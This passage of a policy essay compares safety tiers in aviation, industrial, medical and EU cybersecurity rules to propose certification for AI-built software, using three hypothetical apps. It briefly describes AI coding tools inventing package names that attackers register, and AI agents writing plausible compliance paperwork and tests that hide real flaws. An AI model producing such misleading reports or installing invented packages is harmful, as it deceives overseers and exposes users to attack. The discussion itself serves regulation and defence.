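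Each level has a list of objectives that the developer must show the regulator it has met. For example, the developer must trace every requirement to particular lines of the program, and every line back to a requirement, so that no code is there for an unknown reason.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | As for B, plus tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself |
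| B | Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 | As for C, plus every decision going each way |
| C | Major: a crew under strain, possible injuries | 62 | As for D, plus abnormal inputs, and every statement run at least once |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | Every requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The number of objectives rises most from level D to level C, the first level at which a failure could hurt people. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires heavier testing, and people who did not write the software must check about a dozen more of the objectives. The number of objectives is a good guide to where serious work begins, but it understates the work at level A.

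Level E requires nothing of the developer, but somebody has to do the safety assessment to establish that it applies. Aircraft manufacturers do this anyway, but nobody will do it for a chore rota app. A scheme for AI-built software therefore needs a substitute that takes a minute, such as a few questions from the hosting company before the app goes live.

### Industrial safety functions, levels 1 to 4

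IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to individual safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, distinguishes what a safety function must do from how likely it must be to do it. The SIL expresses that required likelihood.

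For a function that runs all the time, the SIL limits how often it may fail dangerously. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, gives the permitted rates per hour, which are easier to grasp as years of continuous running:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 110 to 1,100 years |
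| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

For a function that acts only in an emergency, the safety integrity level (SIL) limits the share of emergencies in which it may fail. A hazard and risk analysis determines the required level, according to the encyclopaedia of the ILO, the UN's labour agency. Suppose a valve protects a tank whose pressure would otherwise become dangerous once in 20 years, and the owner can accept a burst only once in 10,000 years. The valve may then fail in no more than one emergency in 500, so it needs SIL 2, which covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

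Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure in 10,000 years by running a program and waiting. The standard therefore asks for more demanding engineering work at each level as grounds for believing the rate. *Safety-Critical Rust*, a 2026 plan by the Rust Project, which develops a programming language that prevents most memory errors, shows how the work grows. For SIL 1 and 2, the plan provides evidence of which program branches the tests have taken. For SIL 4, it aims for the condition-by-condition testing that aircraft software needs at level A, and for mathematical methods of proof. The plan places SIL 1 and 2 beside aircraft level C, but a maker cannot automatically convert one industry's level into another's. According to Jama Software, a component certified on the aircraft scale needs separate evidence before anyone can claim the equivalent level for a car.

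### Medical software, classes A to C

IEC 62304 covers the software in medical devices, including apps that are devices in their own right. MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?* gives its three classes:

- Class A software cannot injure anyone or damage their health.
- Class B software could cause an injury, but not a serious one.
- Class C software could cause death or serious injury.

The maker assigns the class according to the worst situation a malfunction could lead to, after allowing for safeguards outside the software. A physical stop that prevents a pump from delivering a dangerous dose can therefore put the pump's control program in a lower class. A 2015 IEC amendment brought this risk-based approach into the standard.

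Even class A requires planning, whole-system testing, version control and a record of how the maker dealt with problems. Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62304?* explains that class C differs from class B mainly in requiring a detailed design and stricter acceptance criteria for each small unit of the program.

NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft would replace the three classes with two levels, one for today's class A and one for B and C together. According to IntuitionLabs, it was still a committee draft in 2026. Two levels would give makers less to argue about, but software that could at worst cause a bruise would need the same process as software that could kill.

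### Where the three cases fall

None of these standards was written for the three cases, so the levels below are analogies.

| | Chore rota, case (a) | Clinic system, case (b) | Insulin app, case (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | E | D or C | B or A |
| IEC 61508 | No safety function | Showing the right patient's allergies | Keeping the dose within a safe limit |
| IEC 62304 | A | B, if therapists also ask patients about allergies | C |

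The clinic system's class depends on whether physiotherapists ask patients about latex allergies before using rubber exercise bands. That question is a safeguard outside the software. If the clinics come to trust the screen and stop asking, the same program could cause a severe allergic reaction.

The scales also miss the harm that the clinic system is most likely to do, a leak of nine thousand patients' records, because they measure only injury. A scheme for AI-built software needs a separate scale for privacy and security, and the software's tier should be the higher of the two results.

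A safe dose limit inside the pump would prevent the insulin app from giving the overdose that threatens the toddler. The app would probably stay in class C, since it could still withhold insulin for days or give several permitted doses too close together.

The number of users also matters. Suppose the app just meets the loosest limit for SIL 1, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A single family would see one about every 11 years. But three hundred families run the app for about 2.6 million hours a year, so they would see 26 a year, or one every two weeks. The parent could therefore use the app for years without a dangerous failure, even though it is far too unreliable to share. At the loosest limit for SIL 3, the three hundred families would see one about every four years.

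### How aviation treats people who build their own aircraft

Anyone in the United States may build an aeroplane to their own design and fly it after an inspection. *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2009), a guide from the Federal Aviation Administration, sets out the rules.

To qualify, amateurs must do more than half of the fabrication and assembly, purely for their own education or recreation, a requirement known as the 51% rule. They may buy parts such as engines, propellers and instruments. They may also start from a kit, but if its manufacturer has done 40% of the work, they can pay other people to do less than 10%. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents these builders, confirms in *The 51% Rule* that they may hire someone to finish the wings if enough other work remains for them to do. The rule is hard to police, and the FAA's *Issuance of Final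 Report of the Amateur-Built Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2008) records concern that commercial companies were doing most of the work on many supposedly amateur-built aircraft.

The FAA does not approve the design, because it considers standards for so many different designs impractical. Instead an inspector, usually a private person whom the FAA has authorised, looks over the finished aircraft with its panels open and reads the builder's log. The FAA then relies on limits on how people may use the aircraft:

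- The pilot must first fly it for 40 hours, or 25 if the engine and propeller are an approved combination. These flights usually stay within 25 miles of base, over water or thinly populated land.
- The pilot may not carry passengers during those hours.
- The word "experimental" must appear near each entrance, in letters at least two inches high.
- A placard must warn passengers that an amateur built the aircraft and that it does not meet the federal safety rules for standard aircraft.
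- A fireproof plate on the outside must carry the builder's name.

Amateur-built aircraft crash more often than others. The fullest study, *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that they made up nearly 10% of the general aviation fleet (roughly all civil flying outside the airlines) but had about 15% of its accidents in 2011. Aviation Safety's *Experimental Aircraft Safety* puts their share of fatal accidents at 21%. In 2010 they had 21.17 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 9.49 for other aircraft, according to Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety*. Australia's air safety agency found that their accident rate between 1988 and 2010 was three times that of comparable factory-built aircraft. A general lack of experience does not explain the gap, since the NTSB found that their pilots had as many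 total flying hours as others or more. But the pilots who crashed had, on average, significantly less experience in the type of aircraft they were flying, and the NTSB recommended better access to training for pilots moving to an unfamiliar type.

The record has since improved. EAA (2026) reports 29 fatal amateur-built accidents in the year to September 2025, down from 40 in a similar period about a decade earlier, even though people flew more. These are counts, not rates, so they cannot show whether the gap with factory-built aircraft has closed.

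American law accepts the extra danger of hobbyist-built aircraft because it falls mainly on people who chose it. Passengers have a warning in front of them, and unproven aircraft are tested away from towns. Hobbyists don't need design approval, but they must accept limits on who else their aircraft can endanger.

Most of this would work for software, but the 51% rule would not. An AI does nearly all the work on a vibe-coded program, so the maker is like someone who hired a builder for the whole aeroplane. The rule makes sense for aeroplanes because someone who has riveted a wing knows what is inside it. Requiring software makers to name someone who has read the program would serve the same purpose, with tighter limits on use if nobody has.

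### Do-it-yourself insulin delivery

Families like the one in case (c) have been building insulin systems since long before vibe coding. In 2013, people with type 1 diabetes and their relatives formed a community under the slogan "We Are Not Waiting". In 2015 it produced OpenAPS, a free program that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. Phone apps such as AndroidAPS and Loop followed. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that no regulator has approved OpenAPS because it is not on sale and each user must build and set up their own copy. This resembles amateur-built aviation, except that no inspector checks the result. According to AJMC, these systems had thousands of users by 2019, including parents of children with diabetes.

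On 17 May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against unauthorised systems after receiving a report of a patient who needed medical attention for an insulin overdose. The Los Angeles Times reported that the FDA generally approves the sensors and pumps individually, but nobody had tested them for use together in this way. The overdose was weak evidence against the programs, because the patient was also using an illegally marketed glucose sensor, and a wrong reading could have caused the overdose.

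Stronger evidence came from CREATE, a trial in New Zealand. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 97 patients, about half of them children aged 7 to 15, to use either a version of AndroidAPS or a pump and sensor without the automatic adjustment. The main measure was the share of time that blood sugar was between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre in the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

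That share rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the AndroidAPS group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about three hours and 20 minutes more each day. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. A smaller trial with 20 participants, which Wilkinson and de Bock (2023) review in a commentary, had results similar to those of commercial automated systems.

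The trial is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence about rare failures. The 44 people in the AndroidAPS group used it for at most 177,000 hours in total. When nothing goes wrong in some number of hours, the true failure rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, at 95% confidence. Here that upper limit is about one failure in 59,000 hours, which would not meet even SIL 1. The result also applies only to the version and pump tested. The three hundred families in case (c) could not rely on it, because an AI has rewritten the app for some of them.

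#### From a hobby program to Tidepool Loop

Tidepool is a non-profit founded by Howard Look, whose daughter has type 1 diabetes. Look told T1D Exchange that in 2018 Tidepool brought the code of the do-it-yourself Loop app into the kind of controlled process that device makers use. The FDA cleared the result, Tidepool Loop, on 23 January 2023, after 767 days. Look attributes some of the delay to the pandemic.

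The clearance documents, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, show how much work lies between a good hobby program and a medical device:

- Tidepool analysed the hazards and linked each risk to a feature that controls it.
- It ran more than 2,900 automated tests on each new build of the app, and followed IEC 62304.
- It watched 51 people use the app in a simulated setting to see whether they made dangerous mistakes.
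- It submitted data from a study of people who were already using the do-it-yourself version or had just started.

In an earlier report on that study, Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) followed 558 new users for six months. The share of time their blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. Tidepool's analysis for the FDA focused on 175 participants who had used the app much as the cleared version would allow. Their severe episodes of low blood sugar fell from 192 to 42 per 100 person-years, and reviewers attributed only one of 23 episodes to the app. But the study had no comparison group, and people may be more likely to try a new system after a few bad months, which would exaggerate the improvement. Some of the reviewers also worked for Tidepool.

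Tidepool Loop requires a doctor to set each patient's maximum dose in the prescription, and the FDA cleared it only for people aged six and over. Either rule would have protected the toddler in case (c). The community also had to wait to benefit from the app, because no compatible pump was on the market when the FDA cleared it, as Tidepool acknowledged at the time.

People wrote Loop by hand, so its clearance does not prove that a vibe-coded app could be cleared too. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that one could, since "compliance is not a property of the code itself" but of the evidence around it. The article proposes keeping the AI-written prototype, writing down its requirements and hazards, and adding checks around it that reject bad data and out-of-range results. Innolitics sells this kind of help. The plan is plausible,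 but a check on the insulin app's results would depend on the limit someone gave it, and if the parent supplied that limit, the check would approve the toddler's overdose.

A scheme could offer the parent something between a ban and 767 days of review. As in aviation, the parent could use the app at home under limits, such as a low maximum dose agreed with the child's doctor and an alarm that no setting could silence. The comparison is imperfect because an eight-year-old, unlike a pilot, does not choose to take the risk. But parents of children with diabetes already decide on insulin doses every day, and they can also get the arithmetic wrong. Other families would be more like passengers, and should wait until the app had passed its test period and somebody qualified had examined it.

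### Drift between tiers

Software can start in a low tier and drift into a dangerous job without anyone deciding that it should, as the clinic system and the insulin app both did.

Amateur-built aircraft also stop being purely personal projects when their builders sell them. According to AVweb's *NTSB Reports On Homebuilt Study*, more than half of the amateur-built aircraft in accidents in 2011 had been bought used. Of the 224 accidents that year, 14 happened on a new owner's first flight. The builder knows how the aircraft behaves near a stall and which gauge reads high, but the buyer may have to learn this in flight. Software passes to strangers far more easily, since a download takes seconds and the developer keeps the original.

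Drift can happen without any change to the program. Suppose the household in case (a) takes in a grandmother, and someone adds "give Gran her heart tablets" to the chore rota. Missing a reminder could now put her in hospital, rather than just leave a bin full. Any scheme that reassesses software only when a new version is released would miss this.

A scheme should therefore list the events that require a maker to answer the questions about harm again:

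| Event | Example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders start to use the software | Two colleagues at other clinics get logins | The hosting company |
| The maker starts to charge | The clinics pay a monthly subscription | The payment company |
| It starts to hold sensitive records | The owner adds treatment notes to the booking system | The hosting company |
| Someone connects it to equipment that can hurt people | An app that only displayed glucose readings starts to send doses | The manufacturer of the pump |
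| People stop checking its output | A parent who used to approve each dose makes dosing automatic | Only the family |
| It reaches a different kind of user | A toddler's parents install an app set up for an eight-year-old | Only the new family |
| Someone else alters it | A family's AI tool rewrites the dose calculation | Anyone who checks its digital signature |
| A safeguard outside it disappears | Therapists stop asking patients about allergies | Only the clinics |

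The maker should be able to keep the software running after an event on the list. The clinic owner could keep using the system in her own clinic while her colleagues waited for it to be checked, much as an amateur aircraft builder flies alone before taking passengers.

Only the people involved can see several of these events, including some of the most dangerous. The software could help with those by prompting users at set moments. An insulin app could ask for the patient's age and weight at installation and withhold doses until a doctor's limit for that patient was in place. The parent in case (c) could have had the AI add those questions in an afternoon.

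An app's maker should also be able to apply for a lower tier when the app can do less harm than before, for example because a pump's manufacturer has added limits and alarms that work whatever the app does. Makers would then have a reason to put the protection outside the program, where a faulty update cannot remove it.

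## How the EU Cyber Resilience Act sorts software into tiers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest tiered regime for software. It entered into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from 11 December 2027. The aircraft and medical standards each serve one industry, but the Act covers most products that connect to a network, from coffee machines to operating systems. It applies whether or not AI wrote the code. According to CMS, an international law firm, the Act's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product developed and markets it under their own name. A maker who had an AI write the code therefore has the same duties as one who hired programmers.

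The Act ranks products by the damage an attacker could do through them, so it is a useful model for the security side of a general scheme but a poor one for physical safety. The Act covers none of the three cases, which is sensible for the chore rota but worrying for the clinic system and the insulin app.

The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), uses broad terms. The European Commission explained how it interprets them in guidance C(2026) 5252, approved on 27 July 2026. The guidance contains 67 practical examples, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent website about the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national authorities will probably follow the Commission's interpretation.

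### Which software the Act covers

The Act covers a product only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Its intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or a network. An industrial sensor with no network interface is outside.
2. Users run it on their own side, usually after downloading or installing it, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains.
3. Somebody supplies it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.
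4. No equivalent law for its sector applies. Medical devices, road vehicles and aircraft have their own rules, and products made only for defence or national security are exempt.

The condition about where software runs matters most for AI-built software, because so much of it is web apps. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains which software the Commission treats as a product under the Act. Phone apps that users install and browser extensions are products. Web apps that people reach only through a browser are not, and neither are progressive web apps, which are websites that can behave like installed apps. Online software is covered, however, if an installed product needs it to work. If a thermostat's owner controls it from a phone, the maker's server that passes on the commands counts as part of the thermostat.

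Charging a price is the clearest sign of commercial activity, but free software can qualify too. The Act's recitals list other signs, such as using the software to sell other services, requiring users to provide personal data for reasons unrelated to security or compatibility, and accepting donations that exceed the project's costs. The Commission has since taken a more relaxed view of donations. Orrick reports that a donation link does not make a project commercial, even when donations exceed costs, unless users in effect have to donate to get access.

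Free and open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share, stays outside the Act unless its maker earns money from it. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) set two conditions for software to count as free and open-source. The licence must grant all those rights, and the code must be public, not shared only with paying customers. A hobbyist who offers a free version and a paid one must comply only for the paid one. An organisation that does the same also has some light duties for the free version, as a "steward".

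The Act also exempts software that an organisation builds for its own use. CMS gives the example of an insurer that writes its own application for managing claims. With AI, the insurer's staff could now produce hundreds of such tools, some holding sensitive records, and the Act would cover none of them.

### The four tiers

A product belongs in the default tier unless its core functionality matches a category on one of the Act's lists. Core functionality means the main features without which the product could not serve its purpose. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the Commission assumes that each product has only one core functionality. For example, containing an operating system does not put a smartphone in the tier for operating systems.

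| Tier | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Smart televisions, connected coffee machines, general shopping apps | The maker |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, password managers, home routers, smart door locks, baby monitors | The maker, if it follows a recognised standard or certification scheme; otherwise an outside assessor |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, systems that detect intruders, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine | An outside assessor |
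| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways, secure payment terminals | An outside assessor; the Commission can make a European certificate compulsory |

The outside assessors are mostly notified bodies, which are assessors designated by an EU member state to check products under EU law. There are four assessment routes:

- Under internal control, makers evaluate their own products, write the technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity. This is a self-declaration.
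- In an EU-type examination, a notified body examines the product's design and development and the maker's process for handling vulnerabilities, as Springlex's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures* sets out. The maker then declares that the products it supplies match the approved type. This is the closest equivalent of UL's type test.
- Under full quality assurance, a notified body assesses the maker's whole system for designing, producing and maintaining its products. This suits a company that releases many products or new versions.
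- For a European cybersecurity certificate, a laboratory evaluates the product under an EU scheme. The scheme for critical products is based on Common Criteria, so it may share that system's habit of testing only what the maker chose to claim.

Makers of important products sold as free and open-source software may use the same routes as makers in the default tier. This is presumably because anyone can read the code and look for flaws, though nothing guarantees that anyone will.

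Sorting by list is easier to apply than the aircraft and medical scales. A maker can usually find the right tier in minutes, and an official can check it without arguing about how badly a failure might end. But a list covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the Commission can add a category only after it notices the need.

### Duties in every tier

Even in the default tier, a maker must assess the product's security risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new ones for a support period, normally at least five years. The last duty may be the hardest for someone who builds an app in an evening and loses interest within a month.

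Makers must also keep a list of the components in their software. This list is especially useful for AI-built software because, as Kemper describes in *Bad vibes for vibe coding?*, AI models sometimes refer to software packages that don't exist and tend to invent the same names repeatedly. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of those names and wait for a maker's AI to install it. The list would show the package, but only someone who checked each entry would realise it was fake.

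Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had 24 hours to raise the alarm and 72 hours to supply more detail. Once a fix is available, the maker has two weeks to submit its last report. Makers must also report severe security incidents. Reports go through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

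Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that this duty also covers products that went on sale before December 2027. The duty continues after support for a product ends. The reporting deadline is counted from when the maker is reasonably certain of the attack. The platform opened without a field for that moment in reports of exploited flaws, so makers need their own records to show they reported in time.

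### When an update counts as a new product

A maker must repeat the assessment only after what the Act calls a substantial modification, rather than for every new version. A substantial modification gives the product a new purpose or raises its security risk in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. The product then counts as new. If a notified body was involved, the maker must tell it about any change that might qualify.

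A change's size does not determine whether it counts as a substantial modification. Adding languages to a menu would not normally qualify, but adding a text box might, because attackers could type into it too. A patch that only fixes a vulnerability is usually exempt, though Addleshaw Goddard notes an exception for security updates that introduce new risks, for example by opening another connection to the internet. After a substantial modification, the maker need not repeat tests on parts that the change did not affect.

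This approach suits AI-built software much better than UL's old ban on unapproved changes, because a maker could keep changing the software with new prompts every week and get a new assessment only when the risk rose. But the maker decides whether the risk has risen, and a maker who has never read the code would have trouble knowing that a request for a nicer login page also changed who can see the data.

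Orrick reports that software variants with different components, configurations or features count as distinct products, so a maker who had an AI build a slightly different app for each of fifty customers might have fifty products. The Commission lets makers reuse risk assessments and documents across a family of similar products if the differences do not affect security.

### Notified bodies and standards are late

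The rules for designating notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026. On 8 September, the EU's official database still listed none for the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies* (2026). Member states are supposed to aim for a sufficient number by 11 December 2026, but designating each one takes months.

The standards are behind schedule too. Makers who follow a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has cited in the EU's *Official Journal*, are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reported on 30 July that the Commission had not yet cited any for the Act. The Commission had proposed giving the standards bodies two more months, until the end of October for some standards and the end of December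 for those on particular products. Two general standards, on vocabulary and principles, passed formal approval in early October, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, with ratification scheduled for 2 November. A ratified standard gives makers no legal benefit until the Commission cites it.

The two delays make each other worse. A company that makes smart door locks may assess its own product only if it follows a recognised standard or certification scheme. Otherwise it needs a notified body, and in early September none was available. This does not block any company yet, because the assessment duties start only in December 2027. But Finland's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-FI, warns in *Business opportunities for notified bodies under the CRA* that a shortage of assessors could keep products off the market.

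The queue for outside assessment may also include companies that aren't required to have one. At a June meeting of the Commission's expert group, participants pointed out that makers of default products might choose an outside assessment too, according to the minutes (European Commission, *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products*, 2026). England's building regulator had trouble keeping up with a small number of tower blocks, even though it already had staff when applications began to arrive.

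### The three cases under the Act

The chore rota in case (a) is outside the Act because the household never supplied it commercially. It also runs in a browser.

The clinic system in case (b) is clearly commercial, since twelve clinics pay for it, but the Act does not cover it either, because clinic staff use it only through a browser. If the owner gave therapists a phone app to install, the app would be a product and the database behind it would probably count as part of that product, so the Act would cover both in the default tier. If she gave them a progressive web app instead, the Act would cover neither. The nine thousand patient records would be equally exposed in all three versions.

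EU legislators left online services to a separate cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers cloud services but generally only from medium-sized companies upwards. The clinic owner's business is far too small to be covered. EU data protection law still applies to the patient records, and the clinics could write security requirements into their contracts with her, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not require her to assess the system before selling it.

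This is a pity, because the rule on substantial modification would have worked much like a building official's rule on changes of use. She would have had to reassess the system when she added patient records, but not after most of her weekly changes.

The insulin app in case (c) falls outside the Act because the parent gives it away and has no business connected with it. Posting the code on a public site does not bring the app under the Act or make the site's owner responsible for it. If a family has an AI rewrite the dose calculation for its own child, that version is also outside the Act because the family supplies it to nobody else. If a company sold the same app, the EU's medical device rules would apply instead of the Act.

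Even without the exclusion for medical devices, the Act would not put the app in a high tier. CMS's list of important and critical categories does not include controlling insulin doses, though baby monitors are in class I. CMS names industrial controllers among the products the Act covers, but they match none of the listed categories, so a controller that opens valves in a chemical plant would seem to belong in the same default tier as the coffee machine.

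The Act takes some account of physical harm. Smart door locks and some health wearables are in class I partly because an attacker could endanger their users, and every maker's risk assessment must consider users' health and safety. But the Act deals with harm caused by security failures, and the insulin app's maximum dose is wrong for a toddler even if nobody attacks the app. The EU deliberately leaves such dangers to other product safety laws. A country that copied the Act's tiers but not those laws would have no rule against that dose.

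### Paperwork that an AI can write

The great majority of products fall into the default tier, where nobody outside the company has to check them before they go on sale. Carolin Kemper, a researcher at Germany's National Institute for Public Administration, argues that an AI can easily produce what this tier requires. The maker must supply a risk assessment and technical documentation, but the Act does not require a person to think them through. An AI agent could assess the risks, change the program to address them, run automated tests and write up the results. Kemper calls this "vibe compliance". The documents would look complete and the program would work, so its flaws might stay hidden until they caused damage.

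This could happen without any intent to deceive. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the file-importing feature passed every test of whether it worked, so an accurate report of those tests would have reassured most readers even though the feature was open to attack.

Makers could write misleading paperwork before AI, but good documents took effort, so a careless maker often had thin ones or none, which gave an inspector somewhere to start. If an AI can write a hundred plausible pages in minutes, careless and careful makers' documents will look much the same. Kemper doubts that even notified bodies would always recognise AI-generated documents. This seems a smaller problem, because a notified body that examines the product itself can find flaws in it regardless of who wrote the documents.

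*Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?*, by the law firm Bristows, concludes that the Act does not ban vibe-coding but that software nobody has properly reviewed is unlikely to meet its requirements. Kemper agrees that such software would probably fall short, but is concerned with companies that only appear to comply, while Bristows advises those that intend to.

The best reply is that checks after the sale can make up for the lack of checks before it. National market surveillance authorities can investigate products and demand their documentation, and a group that coordinates these authorities across the EU was already operating by June 2026. Makers also have a reason to be careful because EU law can hold them liable for a defective product even if they were not at fault. Kemper expects liability to be the main remedy and has less faith in the authorities, who may see nothing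 wrong until somebody gets hurt.

That may underrate the authorities, because they don't have to start from the paperwork. They can download an app and run the kind of automatic checks that Landwehr proposed, at little cost per app. The new reports of exploited flaws will also alert them to some products whose documents looked fine.

Closer investigation will be rare, however. Sensor Tower estimated that there were almost 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026. If authorities looked closely at one in a thousand, they would carry out about 560 investigations, or roughly 20 for each of the EU's 27 member states. That is manageable, but a maker facing odds of one in a thousand may risk not complying. Automatic checks would also miss many of the flaws that AI agents tend to leave, such as letting one customer see another's data.

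In a closer investigation, an authority could also ask to interview someone who has read the program code, and such an interview is much harder to fake than documents.

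## Choosing the evidence each tier must show

Nobody could interview the maker of every new app about its code, so most software has to be judged on cheaper evidence. An insulin app needs more than an interview. To set the requirements for each tier, a scheme's designers need to know what each kind of evidence costs and what it can show.

### Automated scanning

A scanner is a program that searches other programs for patterns known to cause trouble, such as pasting a visitor's text straight into a database command. A scan takes minutes, costs almost nothing and can run again after every change, so a hosting company could scan every app before it goes live, even the chore rota in case (a).

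A clean scan shows only that the scanner found none of the patterns it checks for. If a page in the clinic system in case (b) fetches any patient's record by number, a scanner gives the same result whether or not the clinics are supposed to share patients. Scanners also raise many minor warnings, and a maker who cannot read the program cannot tell which ones matter.

### Tests and coverage

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Coverage measures how much of the program the tests run. Suppose the insulin app in case (c) stops the pump when blood sugar is both low and falling. At the strictest level for aircraft software, the developer would need tests showing that each condition can change what the pump does while the other stays the same.

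Coverage helps find mistakes in existing lines of code but doesn't reveal missing ones. The insulin app has no line about the patient's age, so its tests could meet the aircraft standard without anyone noticing that the maximum dose is wrong for a toddler.

Passing every test is weaker evidence of correctness than it sounds. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 500 real software problems, and 85% of its solutions passed tests it had never seen. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which each solution behaved differently from the known correct one. Only 58% of the 500 solutions passed both checks, so nearly a third of those that had passed the tests were wrong.

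Philipp (2026) points out in *The Prover Is the Judge* that an AI that writes both a program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, relies on outside checks, such as test answers published by a standards body. The clinic owner could similarly ask a colleague to write down twenty situations and their correct outcomes before seeing the system. One situation might be a receptionist at one clinic searching for a patient who attends another.

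### How much testing can show about rare failures

Even excellent tests cannot show that a program fails extremely rarely. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, a tester can rule out any rate that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/T. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/T.

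| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running nonstop | Three hundred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours (loosest limit for SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million hours (loosest limit for SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 11 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,100 years |

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 1.14 million years before failing once. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still leave an average wait of 114 years.

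Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers removed a program's faults one at a time. They estimated that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program met the same target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

If the parent in case (c) relied on the three hundred families already running the app to complete the six weeks in the table, those families would be the test subjects. The arithmetic also holds only under strict conditions. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, requires that somebody notice every failure and that the inputs during the trial match those in later use. In one of Ladkin's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but when they switched on a GPS jammer, the program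 soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours without a jammer would have revealed this. Similarly, a year of safe use by schoolchildren is weak evidence that the app is safe for toddlers, and the count of hours returns to zero when a family's AI rewrites the app.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow programs that a computer can test much faster than real time. The insulin app may qualify, because it calculates a dose only once every five minutes. The 30 million hours for SIL 3 come to 360 million calculations. At a tenth of a second each, these would take one computer about 14 months, or 400 computers about a day. A flight control program runs ten or more times a second, so its testing can't be sped up this way. But the simulated patients would have to vary as much as real ones, and something other than the app would have to judge whether each dose was safe.

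### Human review

A good reviewer, unlike a scanner or a coverage tool, can notice what a program leaves out, as an engineer asked to sign the insulin app probably would. But reviewers can trust machines too much. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites research showing that experts as well as novices overlook errors in automated work, and that training alone does not prevent this. In another experiment, an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. Tan concludes that a recorded approval proves who had the authority to accept the work, but not that the work is right.

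Reading code is slow, so reviewers should start with the parts that can do harm. In the insulin app, these are the dose calculation and the pump commands. Reviewers can read the menus and charts later. AI models can also review programs, but whether their approval should count depends on who is certifying.

### Records of the development process

Testing cannot confirm the failure rates that aircraft need, and reviewers miss defects. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of the avionics guidance gave no advice on statistically predicting reliability from development data because they had no confidence in the available methods. Avionics regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence that the developers worked carefully.

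Certification can require a great deal of evidence. NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, a checklist for software that flies with a crew, requires developers to trace each hazard to a requirement, and from there to the design, the code and a test. They must also supply training records, proof that they resolved every peer review finding, reports from independent verifiers and signed acceptance of the remaining risks. Any use of AI in the flight software needs approval before deployment.

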